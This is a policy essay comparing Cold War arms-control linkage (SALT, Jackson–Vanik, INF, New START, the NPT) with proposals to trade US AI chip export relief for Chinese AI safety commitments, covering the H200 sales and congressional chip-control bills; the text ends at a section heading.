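President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting Soviet help to end the Vietnam War. Soviet leaders wanted the talks on long-range nuclear weapons that became the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Nixon insisted on linking better relations to progress on other issues, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. In identical letters to his secretaries of state and defense that February, he argued that the superpowers could not cooperate for long in one place while confronting each other in another (*Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*).

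Nixon's own officials undercut him in May 1969, when an American envoy, acting under instructions, told the Soviet ambassador that Washington hoped to discuss a date and place for SALT soon. In a note published by the Office of the Historian, national security adviser Henry Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed. The talks opened in Helsinki that November, although the Soviet Union had done little to end the Vietnam War.

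Soviet leaders later passed up a chance to use linkage themselves. In May 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked. Leonid Brezhnev received him anyway, and they signed the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles (*Nixon and Arms Control*, University of Virginia Press).

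The Soviet Union wanted American grain and credit, and the two governments signed a trade agreement in October 1972, so the prospect of trade may have helped bring about SALT I. But they had other reasons to limit missiles. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and military advantage together in the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance. SALT I shows that arms talks can continue during a war in which the two sides back opposing armies, but it does not show that tying arms control to other issues, such as trade, produced the agreements.

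### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

The 1972 trade agreement would have given Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the same ordinary tariffs as goods from most American trading partners. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to make that status depend on freer emigration, above all for Soviet Jews. They were responding in part to a "diploma tax" the Soviet government had imposed on educated emigrants in 1972, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*.

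The pressure worked for a while. Soviet leaders promised exemptions from the tax and then set it aside as the trade bill neared passage, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. In October 1974 Kissinger reached an informal agreement with Jackson on emigration. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko objected in a letter, which the Soviet news agency TASS published while Congress was still debating the bill. A Soviet record in the UMD Digital Archive describes Kissinger's anger at the publication. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that the legislation was an open attempt to interfere in Soviet internal affairs.

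President Gerald Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975. Eleven days later Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the trade agreement into force. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the law passed.

The emigration condition may not have been the main cause of the Soviet rejection. Congress had also capped loans to the Soviet Union from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, at $300 million over four years. JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* reports that Vanik denied emigration was to blame. He and Jackson had an obvious interest in denying it, but the denial is plausible because the cap greatly reduced what Soviet leaders would receive for a public concession. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the rejection was due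 to the humiliating condition and how much to the disappointing loans.

The failed trade bargain did not end arms control. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second SALT treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, and the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) documents further SALT talks after the rejection. The amendment stayed in force against Russia until 2012, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. A country that accepts a condition written into American law cannot count on Congress to remove it when the original grievance is gone.

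### SALT II and the grain embargo

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In early January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union and tightened controls on high-technology exports.

The US grain embargo failed to get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan. Argentina and other exporters replaced much of the grain, American farmers complained, and President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. The Senate never voted on the SALT II arms control treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them.

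Carter imposed the grain embargo to punish the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, not to bargain over missiles, so it is weak evidence on whether trade can be used to secure arms control. The invasion was also not the only reason SALT II failed in the Senate, where it had faced serious opposition throughout 1979. But the treaty's limits outlasted both the embargo and any chance of ratification. Each government could count the other's launchers by satellite without permission, and each expected that breaking the limits would lead the other to build more.

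### Gorbachev unties the package

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield, to the laboratory. Reagan refused. In *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), he complained that Gorbachev had tied every area of nuclear arms control into one package aimed at killing SDI. Days later a Kremlin spokesman ruled out a separate deal on medium-range missiles in Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*.

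Early in 1987, American visitors told Soviet officials that the package made further progress impossible (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019). The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, debated its response in February. According to minutes held by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev complained that Reagan was playing for time to develop SDI, but he thought that untying the package would make the greatest impression on world opinion. On 28 February he announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate separately on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Reagan said this removed a serious obstacle (Reagan Library, 1987), and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty on 8 December.

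Moscow made a real concession when it untied the package. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton call the INF Treaty hugely unequal and say it was all that Soviet leaders could salvage from a much larger plan. Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington and won no limit on SDI. It accepted these terms because the treaty still served Soviet interests, above all by removing American missiles from Europe.

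Gorbachev's decision was one of several changes between the failed talks of the early 1980s and the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give much of the credit to less intrusive inspections. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political upheaval in both countries also helped, because leaders who had been sure their rival would cheat became less sure and could justify risking a closely monitored agreement. She points to the new leadership in Moscow and to Reagan's troubles after his party lost the 1986 midterm election.

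China would be making a similar choice if it negotiated limits on AI while American chip controls stayed in place. It could lose more, though, because the controls already restrict the computing power available to Chinese developers, while SDI was a future threat that Soviet engineers might find cheap ways to defeat.

### How sanctions reached New START's inspectors

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The negotiators kept their dispute over missile defence mostly out of the binding limits, but acknowledged the connection between offensive and defensive weapons in the preamble. The Russian *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) recalls that Russia added a statement that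 the treaty could survive only if the United States did not expand its missile defences. This arrangement made agreement possible in 2010 and gave Moscow a complaint it could raise later.

The treaty survived for years as US–Russian relations worsened. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, but inspections continued and both countries met the limits on time in 2018. In 2021 President Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to new negotiations, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

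The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and imposed broad sanctions. That August, Washington gave notice of an inspection and Moscow barred it. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the loss of normal flights and the closure of allied airspace had upset the parity between the two sides (JURIST, *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*, 2022). Russian officials also complained about visas. The State Department replied that sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections in the United States (Bugos, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, 2022).

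The United States also linked issues. It paused arms control talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in September 2022 it said that talks on a successor to New START depended on resuming inspections.

Vladimir Putin suspended New START in February 2023. By then, inspectors' travel problems were a small part of Russia's case. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia Suspends START Treaty* also cites American support for Ukraine, missile defence, Ukrainian attacks on Russian bases and more than 100 American weapons that Moscow said Washington had wrongly stopped counting. The Polish institute PISM, in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), interpreted the suspension as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine. Diplomats could have solved a visa problem, so the travel complaint looks at least partly like a pretext. The main cause was the war rather than economic conflict. Sanctions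 still gave Russia a plausible argument that the inspections had become one-sided, and negotiators could have weakened that argument by exempting inspectors' visas, flights and payments in advance.

Russia promised to keep New START's numerical limits and to go on exchanging notices of missile launches. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not formally answered Putin's offer to observe the limits for another year, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. As with SALT II, the part of the agreement that each government could monitor on its own lasted longest.

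### Trade terms written into agreements

Economic measures have a better record when they are written into an agreement. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from selling nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor its use. Buyers get civilian technology in return for accepting checks that they are not making a bomb.

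Supplier countries tightened these terms after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 made major sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. In 1976, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened to cut nuclear cooperation. But South Korea also depended on American troops, so the case doesn't show how much the threat to nuclear supply mattered on its own. Pakistan built a bomb despite these controls, using stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought through front companies. Supply conditions work best on countries that lack alternatives and want the technology for civilian use.

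The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Its members banned imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and later banned exports to them, so a country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers. In 1990, members also agreed on a fund to pay developing countries to comply. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

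The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for agreements that need wide participation, but manufacturers were already developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no country expected to gain a military advantage by making more of them. Neither is true of advanced AI. Because almost every country joined, there is also little evidence of whether the trade bans could have pressured a determined holdout into joining.

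Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed those steps. Sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, and it took these steps in exchange for relief.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with the limits on its nuclear program. The returning American sanctions drove European companies out of Iran as well. Iran waited about a year before exceeding the limits, and in February 2021 it cut back inspectors' access. The exchange of economic relief for inspections had worked as designed for more than two years, so its collapse does not show that such exchanges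 are unworkable. But the United States could restore sanctions in months, while Iran needed years to rebuild the nuclear capacity it had dismantled.

### What inspection gives away

Inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn things that help their government fight or outbuild the country they inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. They study the Cold War, the great powers between the world wars, and Iraq after 1990, arms races that account for almost 40 percent of global arming over the past two centuries.

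In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The first state keeps a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. S is the total value the deal creates for both states, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying to build them, and λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period. τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the value today of a benefit one period later.

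Suppose that δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6, k is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. The deal then holds only if τ is at least 0.43. If technical progress raises λ to 0.25 and nothing else changes, τ must be at least 0.59. Now suppose that any inspection that pushed τ above 0.5 would expose the inspected country to attack. A deal is then possible at the slower rate of progress but not at the faster one, even though the two governments trust each other equally in both cases.

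The interwar powers agreed to limit battleships in the 1920s because spies could observe the ships during the years they took to build. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could detect the switch. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want France to learn how few munitions the British had.

The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. American officials first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final terms gave inspectors access to one missile production site in each country. At the Soviet site, a sensor could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded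 that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence from inspectors.

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) agrees that proving compliance without helping spies is a central technical challenge, but he first considers why rivals negotiate at all. That caution fairly applies to Coe and Vaynman's argument that satellites allowed SALT I to succeed where a 1964 American proposal for a missile freeze had failed. The Soviet Union was also far behind in 1964 and close to parity by 1972, so its leaders had another reason to refuse the freeze and accept SALT I.

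### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cold War history gives little evidence about how a trade war affects safety talks between large trading partners. The Soviet Union bought only about 2 percent of American exports in 1979, much of it grain, while the United States and China traded about $580 billion in goods in 2024. Soviet leaders had little trade to withhold, so they often showed displeasure through the arms talks. China has more ways to retaliate, which may make it less likely to cancel talks over a trade dispute, though it has suspended talks over Taiwan.

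CoCom is the closest Cold War counterpart to the chip controls, but it mostly denied the Soviet Union goods that Soviet buyers had never been able to purchase freely, whereas the chip controls took away products that Chinese companies were already using. CoCom also covered machine tools and computers, while the arms control treaties counted missiles. An AI agreement would probably count the same chips that Washington withholds, so a dispute over export licences could spread to inspections more easily than one could during the Cold War.

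Rough parity helped make SALT possible, but China lacks parity with the United States in both nuclear weapons and AI chips. Liang reports that after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" because the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first. Chinese officials could make the same argument about AI. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample because the two sides accepted very unequal cuts, but the country with more missiles gave up more.

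The non-proliferation regime is a better guide to AI than the superpowers' missile treaties. Governments owned the missiles, but private companies build and run most frontier AI, and non-proliferation inspectors already work in commercial power plants. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few other secrets, which they use to explain why the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Data centres are often civilian, but they hold many secrets, including the models themselves, the methods used to train them and customers' data. A large data centre is as hard to hide as an interwar battleship, but outsiders cannot easily tell what its chips are doing, as with an interwar factory that could make airliners or bombers.

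A government could also misread a refusal to admit inspectors. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept blocking inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. It feared that Washington would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him, and American intelligence had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If a Chinese or American company refused to let inspectors into a data centre only to protect its models, the other country's government might make the same mistake.

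## Easing chip controls in exchange for safety commitments

Under a proposal known as chips for safety, the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips in return for AI safety commitments from China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar exchange, in which countries received civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspectors. Washington has eased chip controls several times since mid-2025, but in return for money or magnets rather than safety commitments. Several specialists who want the US–China AI dialogue to succeed oppose the proposal.

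### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

Companies tend to build trade networks around a few hubs. For example, once most banks send payment messages through one service, new banks gain by joining it, and rival services struggle to attract customers. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that governments can use hubs built for efficiency as tools of coercion. A government with power over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

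To gather information through a network hub or cut others off from it, a government needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that control. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, American agencies could obtain information from American companies, but no American institution had the power to cut other countries off.

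The US Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a licence for almost any advanced AI chip, but it has little ability to see how the chip is used after the sale. This is nearly the reverse of the internet, where monitoring is easier than denying access. Refusing licences may bring China to negotiate, but a safety agreement also depends on being able to monitor what is happening.

According to Fishman in *Foreign Affairs*, a country needs a near monopoly in a market, not just the lead, to create a chokepoint. The United States has a near monopoly in AI chips through Nvidia, and China has one in rare earths, of which it refines about 90 percent.

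A government that controls a chokepoint can threaten to deny access or offer to grant it. If a threat works, the government never has to carry it out, whereas it has to honour an offer that is accepted. The United States has already carried out much of its threat through the chip controls. It can still threaten to cut off what remains, such as older chips or rented computing power, but its larger source of leverage is now the offer to restore access. However, American officials imposed the controls mainly to slow Chinese AI, so the better the controls work, the more Washington gives up by easing them.

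### What each side would give

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out an early design for conditional access, named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with poorer members and prevent non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the group because together they can deny outsiders the necessary chips and data centres.

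O'Keefe left membership in the scheme open to most countries that accept the terms, rather than designing it as a deal with China, though he thought China might eventually have to join. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a more direct exchange with Beijing. The table compares the two proposals.

| Term | O'Keefe's group | Mallaby's deal |
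|---|---|---|
| What is given | Access to advanced chips and models, with aid such as computing capacity or cash | Looser US chip controls |
| What is promised | Safety rules for frontier AI at home, and no spread of dangerous systems to non-members | Government review of models before release, and an end to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt |
| Who checks | International inspectors, other members and national intelligence agencies | Each government reviews its own developers |
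| What happens on breach | Expulsion and loss of access | Left open |

A bilateral deal would need answers to the last two questions. Suppose Washington offers China licences for 400,000 chips over four years, and in return Beijing promises to test every model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute and to stop companies from publishing any model that shows dangerous hacking or weapons skills. If a company publishes one anyway, Washington withholds the remaining chips.

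American officials could check the promise about publication without entering China, because they could download and test published models. They would find it much harder to know whether China had tested every large model, including those companies kept private.

### The case for a trade

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after an eight-day book tour of China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and found that people raised safety unprompted. Officials from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. His sample is small, and people who attend a talk about a book on AI are probably more interested in AI's risks than most. His translator warned him that few people in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate.

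Mallaby's argument for a deal relies more on what Chinese models could do. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, criminals and terrorists everywhere could use it, and no American law could stop them. He therefore thinks the United States needs China's agreement, and that looser chip controls would be a reasonable concession. He estimates that the controls have left China only about six months behind. He would not give them up unilaterally, and thinks talks could begin while they remain in force.

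Others share his doubts about the controls. A commentary in Lawfare argues that three years of restrictions opened no durable gap, and that the gap narrowed. Paul Triolo, a consultant, warns that tighter controls would make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory, a website that covers Asian politics.

But if American chips make little difference to Chinese AI, Beijing has little reason to make safety commitments to get them. The chips could still benefit China more than selling them would harm the United States, because Chinese companies could use them for commercial work, such as running chatbots for customers, which matters less to American security than training the next leading model. The two governments would then be bargaining over which uses to allow, but a licence cannot easily separate those uses because the same chips can do both.

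### Objections from supporters of dialogue

Singer wants Washington to again refuse to ease chip controls in exchange for safety commitments. He sees more promise in China's own growing interest in safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that its results resembled Anthropic's. If Chinese developers will test their models anyway, the United States would be easing controls to get something it could have without a deal. This is a strong argument against trading chips for testing, but a weaker one against trading them for limits on training or publication, which Chinese companies have commercial reasons to resist.

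Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, objects that a government cannot do safety work well if it does it only as a concession. Nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful models safe, so progress takes sustained effort from people who want to solve the problem. He recommends that the Americans walk away if Chinese officials come only to bargain over chips. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two compare methods.

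He is probably right about research and testing, where a reluctant laboratory could run easy tests and report good results. His objection applies less to promises whose results outsiders can observe. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran removed whether or not Iran wanted to remove them. Outsiders could similarly check a promise not to publish a dangerous model, but not a promise to investigate how models deceive their operators.

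MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading more powerful chips for Chinese limits on open-source models. They think officials should consider red lines only after the two sides have built some trust. They also advise keeping chip controls out of the safety talks, which protects the easier forms of cooperation but leaves open how Washington would get Beijing to accept a limit it considers burdensome. The two governments could still negotiate a trade involving chips outside the technical talks.

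Mallaby told The Wire China that two of his friends disagree with him for other reasons. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School doubts the comparison with nuclear treaties, because negotiators can define a nuclear weapon but would struggle to define an unacceptable use of AI. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as training requires more compute. If so, relief from the controls will be worth more to China later, and Washington should not offer it yet.

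### What Washington asked for when it sold the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and the US government published the licensing terms in January. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) lists the main conditions, which required sellers to give the US government a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing. The government takes its share as a 25 percent tariff, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

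By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

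Fudan University wrote on 25 May that no H200s had reached Chinese companies despite US approval. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University also blamed the American terms, saying that testing in the United States raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. It added that Beijing could see the revenue share as a tax on China's computing industry, and accepting the terms as recognizing Washington's authority over supply chains.

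Some H200s did arrive later. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought some in October despite being on a US export blacklist. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Either political pressure or weak Chinese demand could explain the halt.

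None of the reported conditions concerns AI safety. American officials were trying to answer critics who feared that the chips would strengthen the Chinese military. According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter, the Commerce Department gave Nvidia its draft conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. Teter then described the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call. The companies could have agreed to rules on how they used the chips, but they could not have made a safety commitment on behalf of the Chinese government.

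Washington probably did not seek such a commitment in private. Both parties were attacking the administration over the sales, and it had promised robust conditions, so it had good reason to publicise a Chinese safety pledge. At the May summit, US Trade Representative Greer said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the H200 had not come up, then said it had.

The H20 and chip-design software deals of 2025 followed the same pattern. Farrell points out in *The Weaponized World Economy* that other powers now have chokepoints of their own. When American factories are short of magnets, China can offer magnets in exchange for looser chip controls, without any commitment on safety, and American negotiators will be tempted to accept.

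The H200 decision is also poor evidence that easier trade helped bring about the AI dialogue. The relaxation came with terms Chinese officials disliked, and the chips had not arrived when Beijing agreed to talk.

China would probably object to a safety condition attached to a licence for the same reasons it objected to the tariff and the testing. According to Fudan University, China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Beijing might more readily accept an agreement between governments that subjected American developers to the same tests.

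### Chips that Washington cannot take back

If China ended its testing programme, which it could do in a day, the United States could not retrieve chips from a Chinese data centre. How much this matters depends on how China gets access to the chips. In the table, China breaks the hypothetical deal for 400,000 chips after two years.

| Form of access | Chips China keeps | Access Washington can still withhold |
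|---|---|---|
| All chips delivered at the start | 400,000 | None |
| 100,000 chips delivered each year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Use of 400,000 chips rented in overseas data centres | None | All of it |

Annual deliveries limit the damage, but after the fourth, China has no more deliveries to lose by breaking its promise. American officials can foresee this, so they have reason to withhold the fourth batch, which gives Chinese officials less reason to keep the promise while they wait for it. A deal with no fixed end avoids this problem. Such a deal is workable because chips age quickly, and a company that wants to train leading models needs new ones every few years.

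Renting out computing power would give Washington the most control. A cloud company can cut off a customer almost at once and can see how much computing the customer uses, so renting allows some of the monitoring that chip sales don't. O'Keefe warns against benefits that a member can keep after abandoning the agreement, and suggests dedicated computing capacity as one form of aid.

American policy is moving against letting Chinese companies rent chips overseas. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the November curbs require licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. In principle the government could grant those licences as part of a safety deal. Renting appeals to Washington because China could lose access to a rented chip in Malaysia more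 easily than to a purchased one in Shanghai, but that same risk would put Beijing off. Fudan University says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on supplies that it considers unstable or outside its control.

### Leverage that declines over time

Chatham House argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint because smugglers move them through third countries, developers are getting more from less hardware, and countries can benefit from smaller models that need fewer advanced chips. Chinese suppliers are also improving. Fudan University reports that they accounted for more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. If Chinese companies can soon buy enough good chips at home, Washington should ease its controls in exchange for safety commitments while Beijing still wants relief.

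McGuire's forecast suggests the opposite. China could produce more chips every year and still fall further behind in total compute if American companies add compute faster. Both views can be partly right, because the controls give Washington bargaining power and a lead in compute. China's need for foreign chips determines how much it will concede to get them, while the gap in total compute determines what the United States loses by selling. If China's need falls while the gap grows, Washington will have more to lose from a deal and Beijing will have less to gain.

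Selling chips might slow the decline in US leverage. The Trump administration argues that H200 sales increase American chip makers' market share, and Chinese companies that depend on American chips would have more to lose from a cut-off. Chinese officials can see this too, which helps explain why they did not rush to approve the purchases. Beijing regards avoiding dependence on American chips as a security policy, so Washington can hardly count on that dependence returning.

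O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that if China built an independent chip industry, his proposed group would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. By then, though, the offer of chips would no longer give China much reason to join.

### What Congress could take off the table

A president can approve chip sales through the Commerce Department, but Congress can forbid them. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would require the department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China. Congress could then block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a sale would often need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to block it.

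The stricter version now heading for a vote would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. The bill also includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The White House added language on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

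As of 4 December, the AI Overwatch Act was not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed on 3 December to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The package also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require a means of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chip-making tools to China, including by companies in allied countries. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto, as it did after Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020.

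In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied lawmakers to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued for doing the same this time, urging lawmakers to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. But the three bills have already made it through the stage at which the administration usually seeks last changes, and the scandal over Huang has weakened Nvidia's position.

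Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats, who have signalled support for stricter controls, will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. They would still need Republican votes to override a veto, but the 42–2 committee vote suggests they could find some.

If Congress banned the sale of Blackwell chips to China, Chinese officials could no longer hope that Trump would release them, so they would have more reason to believe that the United States would keep withholding them. But an American negotiator could not promise those chips in return for safety commitments unless Congress changed the law. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the ban would run until at least June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. The Soviet Union's experience with the Jackson–Vanik amendment gives Beijing reason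 to doubt that Congress would lift the ban promptly even if China kept its side of a bargain.

The Match Act, by contrast, could slow the growth of Chinese substitutes and preserve American leverage for longer by making it harder for China to obtain chip-making tools. Beijing has already denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could also respond with its own controls on rare earths, and American negotiators would then have to use some of the preserved leverage to get the supply restored.

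Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have Blackwell chips, so the ban may not remove anything he planned to offer. He could still offer more H200s. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that export rules should protect the American lead in total compute instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. If that is right, offering more H200s would be a bigger concession than it sounds. But Washington has already offered H200s for a share of the revenue, and Beijing was slow to let its companies buy them on those terms.

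## Negotiating from a lead or offering reassurance

Selling advanced chips to China would shrink the American lead in AI, so the dispute over trading chips for safety agreements depends on whether a large lead makes China more or less willing to agree. Anthropic, McGuire and Bessent think the United States negotiates best when it is well ahead. Triolo and scholars in both countries think the effort to stay ahead persuades Chinese leaders that safety proposals are a way to hold China down.

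### The case for a lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for a lead. It compares two imagined futures, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and one in which Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

Anthropic argues that a close race pushes developers in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would give the country in front time to test its models and write rules without being overtaken.

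Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. McGuire told Politico that a wider lead would let Washington design the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them, according to Domino Theory. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told CNBC he doubted the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China were as far ahead as the United States is.

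Chip controls are meant to preserve the US lead. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who led the American team in Geneva before joining Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also wants the US government to act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

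Anthropic would profit from these policies. Its products compete with Chinese models, and it has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It published its paper while Trump was in Beijing and Congress was debating chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. This doesn't refute the argument, but the lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own estimate of what the policies it favors could achieve.

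Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called both for a lead in AI and for slowing its development. In an essay earlier in 2026, he proposed tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The two positions are compatible if the United States first builds a lead and then uses it to slow down.

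### The case for reassurance

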